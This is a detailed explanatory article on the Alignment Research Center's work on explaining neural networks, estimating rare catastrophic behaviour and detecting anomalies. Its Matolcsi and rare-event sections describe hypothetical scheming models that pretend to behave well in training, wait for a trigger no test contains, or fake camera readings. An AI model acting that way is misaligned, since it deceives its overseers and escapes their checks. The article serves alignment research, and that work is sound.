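ARC's second use for explanations was to estimate the probability of very rare behavior. Suppose developers have a reliable but slow program that recognizes catastrophic actions, and only have time to run it on 10,000 of a model's actions. They have a 90 percent chance of seeing no catastrophic actions if the true rate is one in 100,000, and will almost certainly see none if it is one in a trillion. Seeing none therefore does little to distinguish a model that will fail many times in a long deployment from one that will probably never fail.

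A heuristic argument could help if the failure requires several less rare events to happen together. Testing could measure how often each event happens, and developers could use the argument to combine those rates into an estimate of how often the failure happens. They could then report the estimate or train the model to lower it.

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested a simple form of the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, which it called its first empirical paper. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the models in this experiment always output the highest-scoring one. ARC specified a random process for generating inputs, chose tokens that small models almost never output, and compared ways to estimate how often the models would output each one.

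One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that produced the rare token, sampled them more often than they would naturally occur, and gave each sample less weight to compensate. An input made 1,000 times as likely counted for a thousandth as much each time it was sampled. The other approach was closer to ARC's theory. It fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it to estimate how often the model would produce the rare token, without having to find any input that did so.

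Importance sampling and ARC's own method both did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling did best. This was a disappointing result for ARC's method, in a much simpler setting than the one ARC cared about. It doesn't settle which method is better, because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, or at least get close to them, and it could do neither if an AI were waiting for a signal nobody could produce.

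### Whether explanations exist

All of this work assumes that an explanation exists. ARC's confidence in this comes partly from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were threes instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

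The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Each circuit takes 3n zeros and ones as input, returns 3n as output, and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

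With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random function, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits still give none because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

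The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint of reasonable length, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some hint makes the program accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no hint does.

The hint serves as an explanation. The program may make mistakes because a heuristic argument, unlike a proof, can be wrong. If the program were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever a search through exponentially many possibilities would find nothing, there is a short proof that there is nothing to find.

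ARC's conjecture therefore combines the two standards. It has to cover every circuit with the strange property, however contrived, but it can be wrong about one random circuit in a hundred. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, describe it as a way to measure what methods that look inside models can do in the average case. They also note that cryptographic techniques can disguise what an arbitrary model does, so some finished models are inscrutable. ARC plans to build the explanation alongside the model during training, so this doesn't refute its plan, but it does mean that examining a finished model, however closely, won't always reveal what the model does.

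ARC took several attempts to find a useful version of its no-coincidence principle. An early version concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a program could check for that well enough by trying a few inputs, without any hint. Many random circuits also output the same digit every time, so there was no coincidence to explain. A still earlier version, about counting triangles in graphs, turned out to be true, but Jacob Hilton of ARC considered the reason relatively uninteresting because the setting was too simple.

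There is little evidence for or against the final version of the conjecture. Eric Neyman, another ARC researcher, reported that small circuits with the property, generated by a method a reader had suggested, had very obvious structure. This is only mildly encouraging, because small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to spot. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which the program's error rate on circuits without the property can be made as low as desired, though the program may become much slower. Its author was inclined to think the conjecture is false. But a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, so it would probably be hard to find.

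Dunbar and Aaronson tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks. They asked when a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random function, so that its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. The answer depends on the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its input. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, their correlation rises to about 0.32 after one application of ReLU, 0.49 after two, and eventually close to 1, so a deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input.

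This happens because ReLU has a positive average, about 0.4, over normally distributed inputs. Subtracting that average makes the correlations shrink toward zero instead. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that any nonlinear activation function with an average of zero has this effect if the network is wide enough for its depth, and they proposed such networks as a new setting for the conjecture. Their result gives researchers a suitable place to look for coincidences, but it concerns untrained networks and doesn't show that the coincidences have explanations.

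According to the preface to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the conjecture dates from 2023, and ARC's belief in its overall agenda rests partly on it. ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while. If it were false, ARC might lose faith in the idea that neural networks can be explained, and change direction.

### A former researcher's objections

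David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical that its plan could work. In 2025, with ARC's support, he published three posts about the obstacles. He reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while he put it at about zero. His colleagues' figure isn't directly comparable with Christiano's 50 percent in 2021, which was the chance that any solution to ELK exists. Matolcsi also warned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu, another ARC researcher, saw the plan.

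**Finding explanations.** Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model has picked up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. An explanation therefore has to take some such facts as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will miss a model that is only pretending to behave well.

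ARC hoped to handle this by scoring explanations in a way that favored explaining the important things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design such a score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. Newton's theory of gravity would explain both facts, so a search for good explanations might use up its whole budget rediscovering that theory and never get to the deception.

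Xu replied that training already solves a similar problem. Developers only reduce a language model's prediction error, and the model learns sensibly which facts to memorize, such as Obama's name, and which to work out from a general rule, such as that apples and pears both fall. A score for explanations could work the same way, so that an explanation takes as given only what the model memorized in training. If a model deceives people on purpose, its deceptive behavior follows from other things in the model, so the explanation should derive the behavior from them.

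Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training selects for whatever helps the model perform well, and an explanation of its scheming might not help at all. The search would have to reliably find an explanation of the scheming while ignoring countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. I think his argument is stronger, because Xu's comparison gives a reason to hope that a suitable score exists but doesn't show how to write one down.

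**Separating harmful from harmless anomalies.** Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted cases. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place. The diamond is safe, but perhaps not for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected false alarms even when a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. His colleagues thought only something more outlandish would cause them, but they agreed that a worst-case solution has to handle such cases.

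ARC proposed exploiting the fact that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If an AI plans to fake the pictures from two cameras, removing half of its planned actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and the other showing an empty stand. If the AI plans to guard the vault instead, removing half of its actions may let the robber succeed, but both cameras will show the same thing.

Matolcsi liked the idea but found several gaps in it. A plan with only 40 actions has more than a trillion subsets, so a search would need a shortcut. An AI might also hire people to do all the tampering, and removing the decision to hire them would leave no half-finished tampering behind. ARC had no answer to the last case, in which the robber is also trying to fake the pictures. An honest AI then has to protect every camera, and removing half of its actions would leave some cameras exposed, so the honest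 plan would look like tampering.

He had a related doubt about catching an AI that turns on its developers. Such an AI might behave well in training because that helps it gain power, and attack later for what is, in a sense, the same reason.

ARC often studied an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the task is to predict when a fast, untrusted model will disagree with it. Matolcsi thought even this problem was hopeless in the worst case. For example, the slow model might choose chess moves by examining every possible continuation, while the fast one relied on trained intuition. They would often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the parts of one calculation to the parts of the other.

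In his third post, *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi supposes that a model does something catastrophic only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that 2 in 10,000 prompts have each property. If the properties are independent, all three will occur together in about 8 in a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Which rate is right depends on the prompts people write, so studying the model's weights can't settle it. ARC replied that it only needs to know as much as the model does about how such properties are connected. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable but could never find out exactly what it meant.

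A scheming AI could also choose a signal that no test will include. In Christiano's example, the AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody had factored when Matolcsi wrote. The AI could easily check the factors once it saw them, but they would be astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test prompts that people could describe in advance. Even a perfect estimate of the danger would therefore be so close to zero that training to reduce it would have no effect. ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method.

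In his reply to the posts, Hilton didn't try to rebut these objections. He was most worried about the false alarms, the estimates too small to affect training, and the facts a model has simply picked up. He thought the best case for ARC's work rested on a more modest goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something, and saw anomaly detection and rare-event estimation partly as ways to test it. Matolcsi answered that even this goal would require dealing with facts learned from data. After thinking it over and talking to others, Hilton agreed that no realistic application to alignment could avoid them, though he still expected them to be easier to handle once ARC had a definite notion of explanation.

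### What the worst-case demand produced

By the end of 2025, no alignment method had passed ARC's test. ARC also hadn't found a simple case that shows why alignment is impossible, which Christiano had described as a second kind of success. It had rejected several methods, developed some new mathematics, and posed several problems that other people could work on.

The problems ARC posed are probably its most valuable results. ELK gave researchers a concrete way to ask whether a model is hiding something, and Dunbar and Aaronson could work on the no-coincidence conjecture without accepting anything else in ARC's plan. The methods ARC rejected are less useful to anyone who doesn't share its standard.

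The worst-case demand also kept moving ARC's work further from practice. After every way of training a reporter had failed the worst-case test, ARC looked for explanations of model behavior instead. These had to cover anything a model might learn, so ARC needed a general theory of heuristic arguments, and the case for that theory rested on a conjecture that nobody knew how to prove. Each step was reasonable given the last, but developers in 2025 could use very little of the result.

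ARC had expected the suspicion that it was only moving the difficulty elsewhere. In 2022 its main answer was that once it had defined explanations and knew how to use them, finding them would be a well-posed search problem, which is better than a philosophical puzzle. That is a good answer, but three years later ARC still lacked the definition. Hilton concluded in 2025 that ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points where the plan could fail and test them.

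## ARC's newer target of outperforming random sampling

In 2025, ARC set out to estimate a neural network's average output by analyzing its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC had worked on heuristic arguments for years without a benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough. Random sampling provided one, because researchers can test by experiment or prove which method is more accurate.

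### Catastrophes too rare to sample

The target comes from a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates each of the model's outputs and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. They then search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, and train the model to make catastrophes less likely on those inputs. ARC sees two main problems with this plan. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it, and even with a perfect detector, developers can't easily measure the chance of a very rare catastrophe. The new target addresses only the second problem.

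In ARC's example, the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent, so all three hold together for one input in 10¹⁸. At a billion runs a second, random sampling would take about 30 years to find one such input. But someone who understood how the model and the detector worked could measure how often each condition holds separately, in roughly three million runs total, and multiply the three frequencies.

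The answer is only as accurate as the claim of independence, as with Matolcsi's untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. An explanation therefore has to capture how the parts of a computation depend on one another. ARC expects the explanation of a real network to be about as large as the network and perhaps just as hard for people to read, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead.

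### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle (MSP). Suppose a network takes an input in two parts, a context c and a random part x, and the task is to estimate its average output over all x for a given c. Sampling runs the network on 1/ε² random values of x and averages the outputs, where ε sets the precision. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the typical error is 0.005.

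According to the MSP, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, such that:

- The explanation is at most a constant times as long as the list of weights.
- The estimator takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no more than ε² times the variance of the output.
- The estimator is mechanistic, which means that it works out the average from the network's structure and never assumes that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has.

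ARC added the context to close a loophole. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could contain that number and the estimator could copy it. With a random context, there are far too many possible questions for a short explanation to list the answers, so the explanation has to describe something more general about the network.

The last condition has no formal definition. To illustrate it, ARC imagines an estimator whose explanation suggests that the average output is 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator may correct its estimate only for the inputs it has tried, so if there are about a million possible inputs, it has to give an average of about 0.0001. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator may give an average of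 1 only after receiving that explanation.

This restriction makes it surprising that a mechanistic estimator could keep up with sampling. ARC thinks it could because a large enough discrepancy always has a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 binary digits as input, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time. Sampling would reveal this after about 10,000 runs. With so many possible inputs, the gap is too large to be chance, so some structure in the circuit must account for it. Perhaps only the first ten digits affect the output. The explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations of those digits.

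If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it can assume that the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. The improvement is modest, so ARC conjectures only that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee this.

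### Every network, trained networks and random networks

ARC works with versions of the MSP that differ in which weights the estimator has to handle.

| Version | Weights | Explanation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every possible setting | Any short one, however hard to find | Open, apart from special cases |
| "Train and explain" | Those that a training algorithm produces, on average over its random choices | One built alongside the model, in similar time | Partial, for a very wide network with one trained layer |
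| Average case | Random | None needed | Solved for several kinds of problem |

The worst-case version is closest to ARC's original standard, because it covers weights that an opponent has chosen. But it only requires an explanation to exist, which doesn't help developers who can't find it. The "train and explain" version would be useful in practice. If building the explanation took as long as training the model, the total time would double, and ARC would consider that a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

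Nearly all the published results are for the average case. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) describes methods for several problems with random parameters. One problem is to estimate the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random list of three-variable clauses. One assignment in eight violates any given clause, so treating 20 clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 percent. ARC's method improves on this by adding one clause at a time and keeping the best simple polynomial approximation to the result so far. These problems have no learned weights, so the estimator needs no explanation.

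### Predicting a network's output without running it

In May 2026, ARC published its main result so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function, usually ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training starts, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

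Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of a probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones describe lopsidedness and more complicated relationships among several neurons. The algorithm starts with the exact cumulants of the inputs, uses them to estimate the cumulants after the first layer, and repeats this for each later layer until it has an estimate of the output's mean.

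For example, a tiny network might take two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first neuron computes 0.6 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second, so its sum has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The second neuron uses the weights 0.8 and −0.6, which also gives variance 1, and the covariance of the two sums is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which raises each neuron's mean from 0 to about 0.4. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts half the second neuron's output from the first's, we can calculate that its sum has a mean of about 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 without running the network on any inputs.

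The next ReLU is harder. If the algorithm tracks only means and variances and treats the new sum as normally distributed, it estimates a mean of 0.372 after the second ReLU, but the correct value is 0.323. The sum is lopsided because ReLU has cut off one side of each neuron's distribution, and correcting the error requires the third cumulant. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of neurons, so it is usually much closer to normal and the algorithm needs only small corrections. Tracking every cumulant would still take too much computation. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs and nearly 17 million triples, so the precision users want determines how many kinds of cumulant are worth computing.

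For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because there are 1/ε² runs and each uses about n² weights per layer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which summarizes the paper, gives a running time of at most order n/ε² for the best new algorithm, with an error of the same order as sampling's. The advantage therefore grows in proportion to the width. This guarantee holds only at fairly high precision, and it ignores constant factors, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be before the new method is faster.

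ARC tested this on networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide. Its best algorithms were more accurate than sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, and sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. With N samples, sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in N. Using a similar number of operations, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30 percent. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million runs, and sampling would miss it 99 times out of 100. In ARC's 2024 experiments on rare outputs, a sampling method had performed better, but those experiments used trained language models, so the newer result doesn't overturn them.

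Developers could also train a model to reduce such an estimate. During ordinary training, a model may never encounter the situation in which it would do something dangerous, but an estimate derived from its weights could still account for that situation. ARC tried a simple version by training one network to imitate another of a different width. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and matching sampling is still an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. ARC's programs often took longer to run than sampling despite using fewer operations, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize them for real hardware. The most important limitation is that the networks were untrained. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its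 result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Even very small trained networks are hard to understand fully. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had failed to fully understand the next largest one it had studied seriously, which had 432.

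### Disguised networks

Cryptography gives a reason not to wait until training is finished before trying to understand a model. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers from June 2026, applies this to neural networks. If an adversary disguised a model's weights in this way, studying them would reveal nothing about its workings that couldn't be learned by running it. A method that has to handle every possible set of finished weights would then be hopeless.

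Ordinary training probably doesn't disguise a network this thoroughly, but a worst-case method can't rely on that. The objection doesn't refute the worst-case MSP, but only because the MSP doesn't require anyone to find the explanation. Whoever disguised the network could supply the original program as the explanation, but developers with only the finished weights could not recover it.

ARC therefore wants to record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it, so that nobody has to decode the finished weights. The estimator doesn't have to check the resulting explanation either, because developers built the explanation themselves while training the model. ARC considered a version in which the estimator does check, but that version would have to allow extra time in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, that could make each estimate a trillion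 times slower.

How to record structure is still unclear. ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, would reproduce the whole network. That description is very short but slow to use. A better explanation might include a series of longer programs that take less time to run.

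The ARC researcher calls these ideas half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find good examples. In the same overview, he says that ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, its main plan in 2022, and he doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work.

### What the measurable target made possible

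ARC described cumulant propagation in its 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. The details that make the method accurate enough to outperform random sampling are new, and ARC says it discovered them only because it had made outperforming sampling its goal. Nobody can know what ARC would have found otherwise, but its claim is plausible, because a merely reasonable estimate would have seemed good enough when there was nothing to compare it with.

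The target also divides into problems that other people can work on without accepting ARC's views about alignment. One academic could extend the result to transformers while another studied a system from condensed matter physics. ARC had offered outsiders money for solving formal problems before, as its *Matrix completion prize results* describes, but it considered those problems less central to its research or mainly useful for teaching. Outsiders still can't take on some important parts of the plan. Working with real-world data, for instance, requires too much background.

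### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, ARC opened its random-network problem to everyone, with help from AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning contests. Entrants wrote programs that received a network's weights and estimated its average output within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They could use any method, including sampling, and as much help from language models as they liked. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

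AIcrowd scheduled Phase 1 for June and July. Its networks were 256 neurons wide, as in ARC's own tests, but 32 layers deep instead of four. Entries had enough compute to run each network about 65,000 times. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, though AIcrowd was still re-running entries on unseen networks at the time.

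James Henry, one of the entrants, measured how badly depth affected ARC's method. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), a version of the method that tracked only means and covariances had about 39 times the squared error of his own sampling entry. He then replaced some of the algorithm's estimates with the correct values at every layer to see where the error came from.

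| Method at layer 32 | Mean squared error, in millionths |
|---|---|
| Estimates passed through all 32 layers | 60 |
| Correct means supplied at every layer | 1.6 |
| Correct covariances supplied at every layer | 100 |
| Correct values supplied for the last step only | 1.2 |

A single layer added very little error, so the problem was errors carrying over from one layer to the next. Supplying the correct covariances made the result worse, because errors in the covariances had been partly canceling errors in the means. This is a real example of the difficulty with long chains of components.

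Henry reduced the error about eightfold by fitting corrections to the intermediate values the algorithm produced. The corrected method's error was still more than four times that of his sampling entry, and the method was no longer purely mechanistic because it ran each network on 4,096 random inputs. He concluded that sampling was more accurate by Phase 1's measure, but argued that analytic methods are still worth developing for cases where sampling is unreliable, such as rare events. He did this work with Claude, which proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report.

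The depth used at the start of the contest probably helped sampling as well as hurting its competitor. A deep ReLU network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every input, so a modest number of samples estimates the average well. In about six weeks, nobody found a mechanistic method good enough to win at that depth, but this didn't refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm.

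For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with a width of 1,024 neurons and a depth of 16 layers, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries closed on October 17, and the winners were due on November 15. ARC and AIcrowd don't seem to have published a final ranking by early December. A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would be good news for ARC, but less impressive than one in Phase 1, because ARC already knew that its methods do well on wide, shallow networks.

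A program can score well without teaching anyone how to analyze a network, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a second prize for the method it thinks most improves its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 for this prize in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. ARC would choose the winner at its discretion, and was less interested in entries that relied heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code written by language models. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

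### Christiano's odds and his reply to Matolcsi

Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, between the two phases of the contest. He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and produce estimates that sampling can't. He thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. After accounting for the high chance of failure and some smaller benefits, he expected ARC's work over the next few years to lower that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

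He said the plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behavior, so that if gradient descent can find a network that plays chess well, a similar search can find an explanation for why it does. He gave the second bet less than a 50 percent chance of being right. If ARC was going to fail, he saw a significant probability that it would know within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027.

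Christiano also replied to objections that David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised in 2025. He said ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. He didn't know whether Matolcsi would find the answers more comforting, but he said they were bolder, less ambiguous and more falsifiable, so ARC would succeed or fail faster.

One of those questions was which facts can be assumed without explanation. In 2025, ARC thought it might have to assume some facts about chess, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. This worried Christiano, because if the value of a queen can be assumed, it might also be assumed that the model tells the truth. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins against a particular opponent after losing its queen, and do so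 more accurately than by playing the games. Christiano wrote that if ARC fails, it won't be able to excuse the failure by calling the result a brute fact.

Matolcsi had also doubted that anyone could design a score that guides a search to an explanation of a model's scheming that leaves out countless irrelevant details. Under the new plan, nobody chooses what to explain. Training produces one explanation of the whole model, roughly as large as the model, which should help answer any typical question about the model. The estimator handles unimportant details by using more computation on them.

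That leaves the facts a model learns from the world, like the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". ARC is willing to learn these from samples, reasoning that gradient descent may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped the data to do so. Christiano wants the explanation to assume the simplest facts about the data that imply the model's performance. The fact about "Obama" is simple enough to assume, but the claim that the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the model itself, so he expects the search for an explanation to derive it from something simpler.

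Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it. I think Christiano's reply makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can try to explain a chess program in a closed environment, and everyone will be able to see whether ARC's estimates are better than sampling. But the plan is no easier to carry out. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and shift the difficulty to its earlier steps, where ARC has to explain trained networks in the first place.

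### A conjecture that AI disproved

One of ARC's bolder claims was that mechanistic estimators could always do slightly better than sampling, instead of just matching it, but this has already failed. Sampling's squared error after m runs is proportional to 1/m. Adding up these errors for every m gives a sum proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though so slowly that it is only about 14 after a million terms. If an estimator's error shrank a little faster, the sum could stay finite, and ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this.

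The conjecture mattered because it might have replaced the undefined word "mechanistic" with an exact criterion. If mechanistic estimators always had a finite total error, researchers could search for estimators with that property instead, and AI systems are much better at searching for something with an exact definition.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on December 4 that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture in which the estimator may look up only a limited number of values. They checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean. Extending it to ordinary computation may require a standard assumption about which problems are hard, but they now consider the main conjecture very likely false. ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to publish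 when the counterexample was found.

Some of that work is still valid. ARC found estimators with a finite total error for several random problems and for one worst-case problem, a chain of linear operations. The counterexample also does not refute the MSP, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small reason to doubt the principle. However, they are now more pessimistic about finding a simple formal substitute for the MSP. They also note that some refined forms of sampling often achieve a finite total error without being mechanistic, so the proposed substitute would have included some methods that ARC wanted to exclude.

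This is probably the clearest case so far of an AI system settling a question in alignment theory. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes more practical work, in which AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because public benchmarks can measure success, and contrasted them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as ELK.

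ARC spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the start, because AI systems would predictably soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into concepts, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems. It can't give them the MSP as a theorem to prove or refute, because it still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".
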